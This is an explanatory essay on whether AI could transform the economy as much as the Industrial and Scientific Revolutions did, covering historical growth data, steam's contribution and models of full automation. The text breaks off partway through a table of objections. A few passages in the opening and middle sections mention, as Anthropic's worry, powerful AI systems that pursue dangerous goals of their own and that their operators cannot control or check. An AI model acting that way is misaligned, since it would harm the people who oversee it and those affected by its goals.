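# How large the AI transformation could be compared with past technological revolutions, and whether safety methods can keep pace

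## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or research. Since the mid-2010s, some people who build or fund these systems have compared the change they expect with the Industrial Revolution, the turn to steam power and factories that began in Britain in the mid-eighteenth century. Many of them also believe that nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI systems safe. Neither belief implies the other, but developers often state them together.

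Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. In it, the founders wrote that they started the company because they thought the impact of AI "might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions", and they were not confident that it would go well. They wrote that impact on this level could start to arrive soon, perhaps in the coming decade (by about 2033). Their argument rested mainly on growth in computing power. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and in 2019 several of the future founders had worked out "scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably with more computation. If both trends held, AI would become far more capable within a decade, and might by then equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. They allowed that progress might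 also slow or stop.

The other half of the claim is that no one knows how to train very powerful systems to be "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless". A system is robustly safe if it behaves as intended in new situations, under deliberate attack and when nobody is watching, as well as in the tests its developers have already run. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty with chess. A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and people checking a system more capable than themselves would have the same problem. The company treated the difficulty of making such systems safe as unknown, anywhere from very easy to impossible. It connected the two halves of the claim by arguing that fast progress would disrupt jobs, economies and the balance of power between states, which would make it harder for developers to build AI carefully.

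Anthropic also conceded that almost everyone who has said such things about their own work "has been wrong, often laughably so". It thought its picture more likely than not, but added that working on AI might have biased it. A company's announcement that its own product will change history is weak evidence that it will. But Anthropic asked readers to accept only that the picture is plausible enough to prepare for. To rebut that, a critic would need to show that the forecast is very improbable or that the preparations are too burdensome, not just that the forecast is uncertain.

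### Where the yardstick comes from

The comparison is older than Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Roughly, he meant AI that sets off a change at least as great as the one that farming or industry once brought. That leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI could satisfy in any of these ways:

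- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- They could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- A technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

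AI could transform the world through its effects on a few fields, even if it stayed worse than people in many others. Such a transformation wouldn't require "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do every intellectual task a person can.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He thought surveys and trend lines were of little help, so he relied instead on long discussions with a few technical advisers, of whom he named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic, so the statements of 2016 and 2023 should not count as two independent opinions.

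Karnofsky also argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss another epochal transition as unprecedented, because two have happened in about 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. His argument is about how often such transitions happen, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's concession, which is about how far to trust people who say they are about to cause one.

In Open Philanthropy's experience, most readers took the definition to mean something much smaller than intended. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, attributed this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a similar-sounding phrase that usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, such as life expectancy, income per head and war-making capacity. These measures changed much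 more after the first Industrial Revolution than after anything else, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

It was also much larger than the Scientific Revolution of the seventeenth century, which makes Anthropic's wording a little awkward. If the two revolutions differ that much in size, "comparable to" both of them doesn't fix a single bar. (Perhaps the Scientific Revolution did its work later, by way of industry, and charts like these credit it to the wrong century.)

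Muehlhauser added in a footnote that he did not necessarily expect the full effect to show within a few decades. He thought there was a decent chance that developments in AI would have "locked in" the effect by then, much as the eventual results of the Industrial Revolution may have been almost certain by 1810, though most had not yet happened. This version of the claim is more careful but harder to test, because unremarkable growth figures in 2033 would not refute it.

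Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that people used "transformative" for anything from business software to a new epoch, and proposed three levels. All three involve change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that even a motivated group with the knowledge and resources to try could not undo it. "Narrowly transformative" AI would bring such change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to war. Plain "transformative" AI would bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would also change the long-run trend in measures of human progress, and the only precedents they give are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

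Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI" is Karnofsky's "transformative AI", so two people can both predict transformative AI while one means a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and the other means a smaller one. Below, the term has Karnofsky's meaning. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also pointed out that historians do not agree that any single technology, even the steam engine, produced change at the top level alone; clusters of technologies seem to have done so. They thought AI might still qualify because it is a method that yields many technologies, from language processing to robot learning.

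Some economists define transformative AI by what machines can do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, counts AI as transformative only when unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than people. Others prefer a share of tasks, such as 80%, but Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal object in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800, and people moved on to new ones. Their summary of Karnofsky's definition also adds a condition that his wording lacks, that the transition must happen over a much shorter period than the earlier ones. Discussions since then have tended to conflate size and speed in the same way.

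### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026 a large group of economists signed a version of the first half of the claim. The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed at the release on 13 July, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days the number was approaching 2,000, Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

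The text has four sentences, and the first three are hedged. AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". This "could drive" a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and far quicker. It "could bring" risks, such as large-scale job displacement, and opportunities, such as major gains in living standards. The last sentence is an unhedged statement that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions". The ten-year period applies to the growth in AI's power, and the transformation itself has no date. A signatory has agreed that an enormous transformation is possible and that preparing for it is urgent, but has not given a probability for it.

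That explains how such different people could sign. The signatories include Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT whom *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes as the field's most rigorous sceptic of AI productivity claims. Axios attributed the broad agreement to a text that the organisers had kept "tight and vague". Some signatories work in the AI industry, including OpenAI's finance chief, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder (Reuters, *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*). Korinek is on leave from his university to work at Anthropic.

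John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution granted that AI "might have big effects" but disputed that policymakers "must" act. He objected that they would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that no one had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu argued in his own post that the pursuit of AGI amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, so steering has to come first.

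The statement does not explicitly mention systems that their makers cannot control. The only risk it names is job loss, and "guardrails" could mean almost anything. The organisers know the control problem well, since Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) list safety risks among the nine "Grand Challenges" in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. Still, the signatories endorsed the possibility of a very large and fast change, but not Anthropic's claim about safety methods.

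The growing economic literature on transformative AI is not a forecast either. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, the same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, say they asked contributors to a September 2025 conference to "suspend disbelief", assume that something like "a country of geniuses in a data center" exists, and work out what follows. This is a sensible way to study a possibility, but papers that begin from an assumption cannot also be evidence for it.

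### What growth rates add up to

Arguments about how large the AI transformation could be usually depend on growth rates, and compound growth is easy to misjudge. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years, from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 700 | 1.01 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.22 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.34 |
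| 15% | about 5 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

Nobody would notice growth of 0.1% a year within a lifetime. At 2% a year, children end up clearly richer than their parents were. At 30% a year, the economy nearly quadruples in five years.

By the same formula, output growing 20% a year multiplies by about 6.2 in ten years. At 2%, the same increase takes ln 6.2 / ln 1.02 years, or about 92. Institutions would therefore have ten years to make adjustments that earlier generations spread over about ninety. This is the worry behind Korinek's remark, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab release, that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

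"Explosive growth" usually means growth about ten times the recent rate, commonly 30% a year or more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention that threshold as one proposed marker of transformative AI. The rate has to last to amount to an industrial revolution, because one year at 30% followed by a return to 2% leaves an economy less than a third larger than it would otherwise have been.

Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technical progress in an economy, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a factory makes 5% more with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 5%. Extra output that comes only from buying more machines may not raise TFP at all.

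A general-purpose technology is one that most industries come to use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. These technologies often raise productivity only after a delay, because firms first have to invent the things that go with them.

### Four things "large" can mean

People who agree that AI's effects will be "large" may mean the level of output, its growth rate, the breadth of social change, or a change in who or what holds power.

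The level of output can rise a lot without a large increase in its growth rate. Suppose AI makes the economy 20% larger over ten years than it would have been, and then has no further effect. The gain is permanent and, for a country, enormous. But annual growth has risen by less than two percentage points, for one decade, and nobody would call that explosive. Similarly, a sixfold rise in output is the same increase in level whether it takes ten years or ninety-two, though living through it would be very different.

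Breadth is separate from both. Electricity affected nearly every part of daily life, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that it did not by itself shift the trend in measures of human progress the way the Industrial Revolution did. Output figures can also miss broad change, since a free digital service may alter how millions of people spend their day while adding almost nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output.

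Growth models are worst at capturing transformation in the sense of a shift in power. Nuclear weapons changed relations between states without being a general-purpose technology. Surveillance, one route to transformation in Karnofsky's definition, could likewise change who rules whom while GDP grew at its usual pace. Agrawal and colleagues draw a related point from a chapter in their volume, that if AI makes central planning efficient, who controls the AI becomes the central question of political economy.

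The question of who holds power extends to AI systems themselves, since Anthropic had in mind systems that strategically pursue dangerous goals of their own. The safety half of its claim concerns power most directly. A system that its operators could not control might do great harm even in an economy growing at 2%, so someone who expects AI to add little to growth still needs a separate argument that it will be safe.

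## What the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions changed, and how fast

For most of recorded history, average income hardly grew. The standard long-run estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison and the researchers who continued his work. The OECD Development Centre's *The World Economy* gives his estimate that world income per head rose by about 50% between 1000 and 1820, while population grew fourfold. Income per head therefore grew by 0.05% a year, a rate at which it doubles in some 1,400 years. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) puts the rise from 1820 to 2020 at 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold. That is 1.3% a year, which doubles income every 53 years.

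Estimates of the rise in GDP per capita vary. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found a tenfold rise by 2010, while the economist Brad DeLong's figures show a rise of more than thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. Bolt has also compared series based on 1990 and 2011 prices, since the choice affects how countries' past incomes compare. All of these estimates show growth speeding up enormously, but this happened in some countries long before others. According to Bolt and colleagues, the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy by 1950.

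### Britain during the revolution itself

Britain's economy grew slowly while it industrialised. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. The second rate is more than three times the first, but it would count as stagnation in any rich country today. In the first half of the nineteenth century, output per head grew slightly more slowly than in the decades after the Black Death of the 1340s.

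After the plague, output per head grew because each survivor had more land and equipment to work with, and that kind of growth cannot continue for long. In the nineteenth century, output per head rose while the population was growing fast. Output per head in Britain also shrank less often and less severely, which Broadberry thinks mattered more than faster growth in the good years.

Productivity started to rise earlier than the textbook dates suggest. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English total factor productivity (TFP) from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, two of the best-recorded series for the period. In its simplest form their model is

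*w* = *φ* + *a* − *αl*,

where *w* is the logarithm of the real wage, *a* that of productivity, *l* that of the number of workers, and *φ* a constant. Land is fixed, so extra workers push the wage down, and *α* measures how strongly. The Black Death gave the economists a way to estimate *α*, because it cut the workforce for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. Any change in wages that population can't explain then counts as a change in productivity.

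England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, while wages rose. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in between, wages in 1630 would have been higher for the same population. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% *per decade* from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

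They attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to the declining importance of land, as coal replaced sources of energy that needed fields and forests. When they leave out land's declining importance, their estimates show a much sharper jump in productivity around 1810. They also assume that employers paid workers what their work added to output, which they admit is a strong assumption for pre-industrial England. In Gregory Clark's earlier series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas in theirs it nearly doubles between 1500 and 1850, so the estimates for the medieval period are not settled.

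Economic historians have lowered their estimates of productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution itself. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that total factor productivity grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Two decades later, Nicholas Crafts used figures of 0.3% a year for 1780 to 1831 and 0.75% for 1831 to 1873. The large change was that growth continued, rose a little further and spread to other countries, which someone in 1830 could easily have missed even with perfect statistics.

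### How much steam contributed

Growth accounting divides output growth into the parts due to more capital and more labour, and a remainder, TFP growth. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) used it to estimate how much steam power alone raised output per worker. He counted two effects: the increase in steam power per worker, weighted by steam engines' share of national income, and the saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of GDP.

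Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With about 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, the saving was £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which added 0.05 percentage points a year to growth over the forty years. Crafts added similar estimates for railways, which depended wholly on steam, and compared the totals with estimates for information and communications technology in the United States. The electricity figures below come from an earlier paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001).

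| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 |
| Computing, United States | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
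| Computing, United States | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computing, United States | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and for sixty years it made almost no difference to national growth. Crafts cites an estimate by Nick von Tunzelmann that, without Watt's engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. The early low-pressure engines burned too much coal to be worth buying for most purposes. Reliable high-pressure engines made economic sense in textile mills only after someone invented a better boiler in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

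The IMF (2025) mentioned this finding when discussing AI, and added that economies have to reorganise around a new technology before they get its full benefit. With steam, that meant moving workers into factories.

In its best two decades, steam added only slightly more than half as much to annual growth as computing did in 1974–90. Yet economists in those years complained that they could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon.

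The rows of the table are not perfectly comparable. The electricity figures measure growth in total output and include an estimate of spillovers, which are gains in other industries that the makers and owners of the equipment do not collect. These gains came from redesigning factories around electric motors and account for about 0.7 of the 0.98 points in the 1920s. The rows for steam and computing include no spillovers. To see how much spillovers could matter, Crafts credited steam with all the productivity growth in cotton, wool and iron, which added 0.22 points a year over 1780–1860. Even then, steam contributed less than computing did before 1995. Statisticians also adjust computer prices for improving quality, which they cannot do for steam engines, but Crafts put the effect of this difference at less than 0.2 points a year.

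A more basic limit of growth accounting is that it measures what a technology contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it. Without steam, some of the money would have gone into water wheels, so the loss in growth might have been smaller than the figure in the table. But cheap steam may also have made other investments worthwhile, and their contributions are counted under other capital.

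Steam also changed where people worked. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg studied the Corliss engine, an efficient steam engine that spread in America in the late nineteenth century. Water power was cheap but tied factories to suitable rivers. Steam let them locate elsewhere, which helped cities grow. Any gains from crowding firms together would be counted as productivity growth in other parts of the economy rather than credited to steam. Crafts expected these gains to be larger after 1850 than before, so including them would make steam's contribution bigger but not earlier.

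Steam was also only one part of the Industrial Revolution. Crafts thought it "surely misconceived" to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) identifies the essence of the revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention". Measuring the contribution of any single invention misses a change in how readily people invent things of every kind. "Bigger than steam" is therefore a much weaker claim than "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and computing is already bigger than steam by annual contribution to growth.

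### Wages and Engels' pause

British workers gained little from the Industrial Revolution at first. The economic historian Robert Allen called the period of flat real wages "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the English working class in 1845. The usual explanation is that technical progress raised output, but most of the gain went to the owners of capital. Economists who study automation have taken an interest in this account because automation could have the same effect.

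Bouscasse and colleagues disagree about the cause. In their model, rapid population growth held wages down, as it had between 1450 and 1600. If that is right, flat wages were something of an achievement, because in earlier centuries population growth on that scale would have cut them. It would also make the pause a poor precedent for AI, which does not increase the number of people. (Unless, that is, a large supply of AI workers depresses wages in the way a large supply of human ones does, in which case the precedent becomes uncomfortably good.)

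The dates are also in dispute. In the series that Bouscasse and colleagues use, unskilled building workers' wages stagnate during the eighteenth century and rise sharply after 1800, decades before Engels wrote. Crafts concluded that the first Industrial Revolution is not a template for a general-purpose technology doing major harm to workers' living standards.

A composite measure of English welfare described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2022) includes health, working time and inequality as well as wages. Working time and inequality were both rising until about 1800. From then until 1850, higher wages made people better off by about 0.7% a year, although health stagnated. Over the whole period from 1760 to 1850, better health added more to welfare than material living standards did, so wages alone understate the gains, though people who lived through the worst decades would have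 seen little improvement.

### The comparison with everything else

Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* gives charts and the underlying figures for six trends: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. World life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial high. Income per head fluctuated for centuries, but the fluctuations look like a flat line on a chart that runs to 2000. The Black Death killed nearly a tenth of the world's population by his estimate, but had no lasting effect on any of the six trends. The only rival to the Industrial Revolution he considers is the agricultural revolution, which happened before there were records to compare.

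He acknowledges that the early data are thin. He drew the pre-industrial life expectancy line from historians' general impressions. The energy and war-making figures cover only the most advanced regions of East and West. His source on democracy begins in 1800, so he set every earlier year to zero. He found no long-run data on happiness or social life. He also assumes that the Industrial Revolution caused the changes that followed it, an assumption he calls "quite plausibly wrong".

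A reply, *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), raised the problem of measurement error. Errors probably get larger further back, so steady exponential growth might look flat in the distant past because nobody could detect it. This is hard to rule out for war-making capacity but easy to rule out for income. If world income per head had always grown at 1.3% a year, people in the year 1000 would have lived on about a forty-thousandth of what people had in 1820, when nearly everyone was already very poor. Even steady growth of 0.5% would leave them with about a sixtieth. So growth must have sped up at some point, though bad data could still make the turn look sharper than it was.

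### The Scientific Revolution

There is no agreed measure of the Scientific Revolution, the change in the study of nature that ran roughly from Copernicus in 1543 to Newton in 1687. One could count discoveries, but Muehlhauser considered a table of "central events" in the sciences and left it out because it omitted technology and showed little about what people could do with the knowledge. He noted that Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism gave people little additional power until they built electrical devices with them. Leaving the table out is reasonable for a study of well-being, but his charts can therefore show a scientific revolution only through the technology it produces, perhaps centuries later.

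The economic effects came late. English productivity began to grow around 1600, but only by about 0.2% a year, and Bouscasse and colleagues list the Reformation, printing and overseas trade among the plausible causes, but not the new science. With steam, practice came before theory. Cornish tin mines used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but according to Crafts, the theory of heat did not explain why they saved coal until around 1850. Engineers then put far more effort into high pressure, and steam's contribution to growth peaked.

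Historians disagree about how far science caused industrialisation. Joel Mokyr argues that the two were strongly linked through the Enlightenment, which encouraged people to put knowledge of nature to practical use and brought natural philosophers into contact with craftsmen. Margaret Jacob and Larry Stewart make a related case for Newton's mechanics. Goldstone responded to both arguments, among others, in *Thoughts On The Industrial Revolution*. The debate was still going in 2014, when Ó Gráda reviewed a later book by Jacob in *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?*

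Allen instead stresses prices. British labour was expensive and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by burning coal paid for themselves there first. Von Tunzelmann's work on textiles also counts against a simple progression from science to steam to industry, because inventors developed all the famous eighteenth-century textile machines for power sources other than steam. Science was clearly not enough on its own, since the ancient Greeks had Archimedes, and Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine, but neither led to industry. Broadberry combines the two views, arguing that inventors responded to British prices in a society that the Enlightenment had shaped.

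The evidence from steam seems consistent with science playing a modest role before 1850 and a larger one afterwards. If so, science may have done more to sustain growth than to start the Industrial Revolution. It would then account for a good share of the fourteenfold rise in income, but no one knows how to calculate that share, so a forecast that AI will match the Scientific Revolution can't be checked against a number.

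### What "as large as" would have to show

There are at least two fair ways to read the claim that AI's effect on growth could be "as large as the Industrial Revolution". World economic growth per person rose from 0.05% to 1.3% a year after 1820. If AI added the same increase again, growth would go from 1.3% to about 2.6% a year, and many people might not notice for a decade. If AI instead multiplied growth by the same factor, about 26, the new rate would be around 35% a year, which is explosive growth by the usual definition.

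*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) uses something closer to the first. In its "Industrial Revolution-like" scenario, AI raises annual growth per head to 4.1% in 2100, compared with 1.8% without AI and about 2.1% if AI resembles earlier computing. Income would take 65 years to rise fourteenfold at 4.1% a year, and ten years at 30%.

In health, a comparable change would add another 36 years to world life expectancy. A complete cure for cancer would add fewer than three years in the United States, according to Muehlhauser, so a gain of 36 would take something on the scale of slowing ageing. Other measures can't repeat their earlier change. Even abolishing extreme poverty would now reduce the extreme poverty rate by less than industrialisation did, because nearly everyone was extremely poor in 1800 and most people no longer are. The British wage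 record suggests that many workers can wait decades to share in the gains from a transformation.

The comparison also depends on when the Industrial Revolution started and ended. The conventional dates are 1760 to 1830, but Bouscasse and colleagues find productivity growing from 1600, and world growth sped up only after 1820. Crawford (2022), who writes on the history of progress, argues that the revolution belongs to longer and broader trends than its usual definition covers. Some historians have wanted to drop the term, but Mokyr defends it as a "useful abstraction" in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*.

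How AI compares in size with the Industrial Revolution depends on when that revolution is said to end. If it ended in 1830, AI's effect would not need to be large to exceed it, since British productivity was growing by only about 0.3% a year. Extending the period to 2020 makes the comparison a fourteenfold rise in world income, but that rise took two centuries and includes the effects of electricity, antibiotics and computers. Comparisons of speed depend just as much on the start date. Steam took 80 to 100 years from Watt's patent to reach its peak contribution, and longer still from the cruder engines that were already pumping water out of mines. AI looks very fast by comparison when dated from the chatbots of 2022, but it has already taken about 70 years when dated from the first AI programs of the 1950s.

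## Why replacing human labour could raise growth tenfold

Electricity and computing each added more to annual growth than steam did, but neither raised the long-run rate. Output per head in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century. The economist Matt Clancy used this record to argue against an AI growth explosion in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT and at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Besiroglu answered that earlier technologies could not fully replace human labour. A machine able to do everything a worker does would be different, because an economy can build as many machines as it is willing to pay for.

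### Why labour sets the pace

An economy makes things with capital, such as machines and buildings, and with labour. It can add capital by saving part of what it produces, but it can't add workers that way. As machines accumulate around a workforce of fixed size, each new one adds less to output, just as a second sewing machine adds little to what a tailor can make with one.

How much extra capital raises output when labour is scarce depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If it is below one, a shortage of either input holds back total output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, takes the elasticity between capital and labour today to be no higher than one. Rich countries have still kept growing because technology has made each worker more productive, by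 about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Capital has grown in step with output, and workers' share of total income has stayed roughly constant.

### Machines that build machines

Now suppose that machines can do every job, including the job of building more machines. Output then depends on capital alone:

*Y* = *qK*,

where *Y* is yearly output, *K* is the stock of capital and *q* is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. The economy saves a share *s* of its output and turns it into new capital, while a share *δ* of the old capital wears out. Capital therefore changes each year by

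*sY* − *δK* = (*sq* − *δ*)*K*.

Output is proportional to capital, so both grow at the same rate:

*g* = *sq* − *δ*.

Growth equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital (*q*), minus the depreciation rate. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, a *q* of 0.4 gives growth of 5%, and a *q* of 1.0 gives 20%. Growth of 30% needs a *q* of 1.4.

None of this requires new inventions. In today's economy, heavy investment pushes *q* down because there are too few people to work with the extra machines, and growth from investment alone eventually stops. Once machines supply the labour, *q* stays constant and growth continues. If technology also improves, *q* rises and growth speeds up. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

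The result depends on *q*, the amount that a dollar's worth of automated capital would produce in a year. This capital includes robots, data centres, power stations and mines, and the factories that make more of all these, so *q* is a physical and engineering quantity as much as an economic one. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note published by Coefficient Giving, Latham-Proença (2026) says he has no credible estimate of *q*. He uses 18% growth as his benchmark for full automation, but says this is neither an empirical estimate nor his own precise forecast. He takes the figure from simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who assumed a *q* of 0.5 and depreciation of 10%. People in their model end up saving 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, the same growth would need a *q* of 0.92.

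As a rough comparison, the United States today produces about $29 trillion a year from a capital stock that *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) values at $70 trillion, so *q* is about 0.4. If full automation left *q* unchanged, growth would be around 5%, which would be remarkable but not explosive.

### What an artificial worker costs

Capital could yield more per dollar after AI replaces human workers, if artificial workers were cheap compared with the equipment that people use. Erdil and Besiroglu put the average capital per American worker at over $400,000. They estimate that a computer able to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices, if the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and AI software were equally efficient. At that price, an economy could add many artificial workers to each building and machine, and so produce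 more with each dollar of capital.

In their model, growth passes 30% a year, with no technical progress at all, if the cost of an artificial worker is below

*s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

At $15,000, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which Western countries have reached before. The formula leaves out depreciation, but even if 30% of the capital wore out each year, a saving rate of 40% would be enough, and some East Asian countries have saved that much.

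The $15,000 figure is the weak point. A higher but still credible estimate of the brain's computation is ten times as large, which would raise the cost to $150,000. People would then have to save everything they produced to reach 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at that cost, but they expect falling hardware prices to help, since the price of a given amount of computation has been halving about every two and a half years.

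They also leave out robot bodies. An industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000. If that were the price of an artificial worker, their model would give a *q* of about 0.4, the same as today's, and growth would fall back to 5% after normal depreciation. So the case for tenfold growth depends heavily on cheap robots as well as clever software. Nobody knows how far robot prices would fall with mass production. (Many jobs need no body, of course, but the factories and power stations that an expanding economy requires do not build themselves.)

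### Land, and how long the change would take

Even an economy of machines needs land, energy and minerals, which nobody can manufacture at will. Trammell and Korinek handle this by giving natural resources a fixed share of income. Steady growth then equals

growth in technology ÷ (1 − the share of income earned by inputs that people can accumulate).

Today that share is about 33%, the part that goes to capital, so technical progress of 1% a year supports growth of about 1.5%. If machines also did the work of people, the share would rise to about 95%, with the other 5% going to natural resources. The same technical progress would then support growth of 20%, about thirteen times as much.

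If anything, the 5% figure overstates how much natural resources limit growth. Trammell and Korinek report that resources now earn less than that, with no clear upward trend. They also report that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. But if resources became much harder to replace as the economy grew, their share could rise and growth would eventually slow.

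But 20% is the long-run growth rate, and an economy could take a very long time to reach it. With 25% saving, 5% depreciation, technical progress of 1% and a *q* that starts at today's 0.4, growth would begin at about 6% and take around a century to reach 13%. If *q* started at 1.0, growth would be 20% immediately. The same theory therefore allows for a change within a few years or over several generations, depending on what automated capital can produce.

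### Production against research

Trammell and Korinek's main result is that automating production would be enough by itself to raise growth dramatically. It would also drive labour's share of income towards zero, although wages might rise or fall. They revised their review in September 2025 and published a journal version in 2026.

The effects of automating research are less certain. If production still needed people, labour would continue to limit output. One standard estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find implies that long-run growth in output per worker would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows at 1%. More favourable estimates imply explosive growth, and automated research could also speed up the automation of production.

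Their argument about production does not require robots to become cheap, either. If a machine can do a job at a fixed cost and wages keep rising, the machine will eventually cost less than the worker. They conclude that an era of fast growth will probably arrive at some point, whether or not it is near. This seems right if wages do keep rising and such machines are possible, but it gives no date, so it is little help to anyone deciding what to do by 2035.

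They find no sign of the transition in economic data so far. Capital and labour still complement each other, growth is not rising, and information technology is not taking over the capital stock. They point out that a change starting in automated research would give little warning in these figures. That is a fair point, but it also means that the data don't support the theory. A growth explosion through self-replicating machinery should show up first in the supply chains for robots and computers, and they report similarly little evidence of one there.

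They give no probabilities for their scenarios. A later paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), is more tentative about the next few years. It includes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

### How the objections add up

Erdil and Besiroglu give probabilities. They use the usual 30% threshold, measured as the rise in world output above its previous peak in a single year, and ask which objections would prevent such growth once AI can do most or all human work.

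| Objection | Would it block explosive growth? | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | The rules would have to hold for decades, perhaps worldwide, against huge incentives to break them |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely | The last tasks are the most valuable, so growth would surge late |
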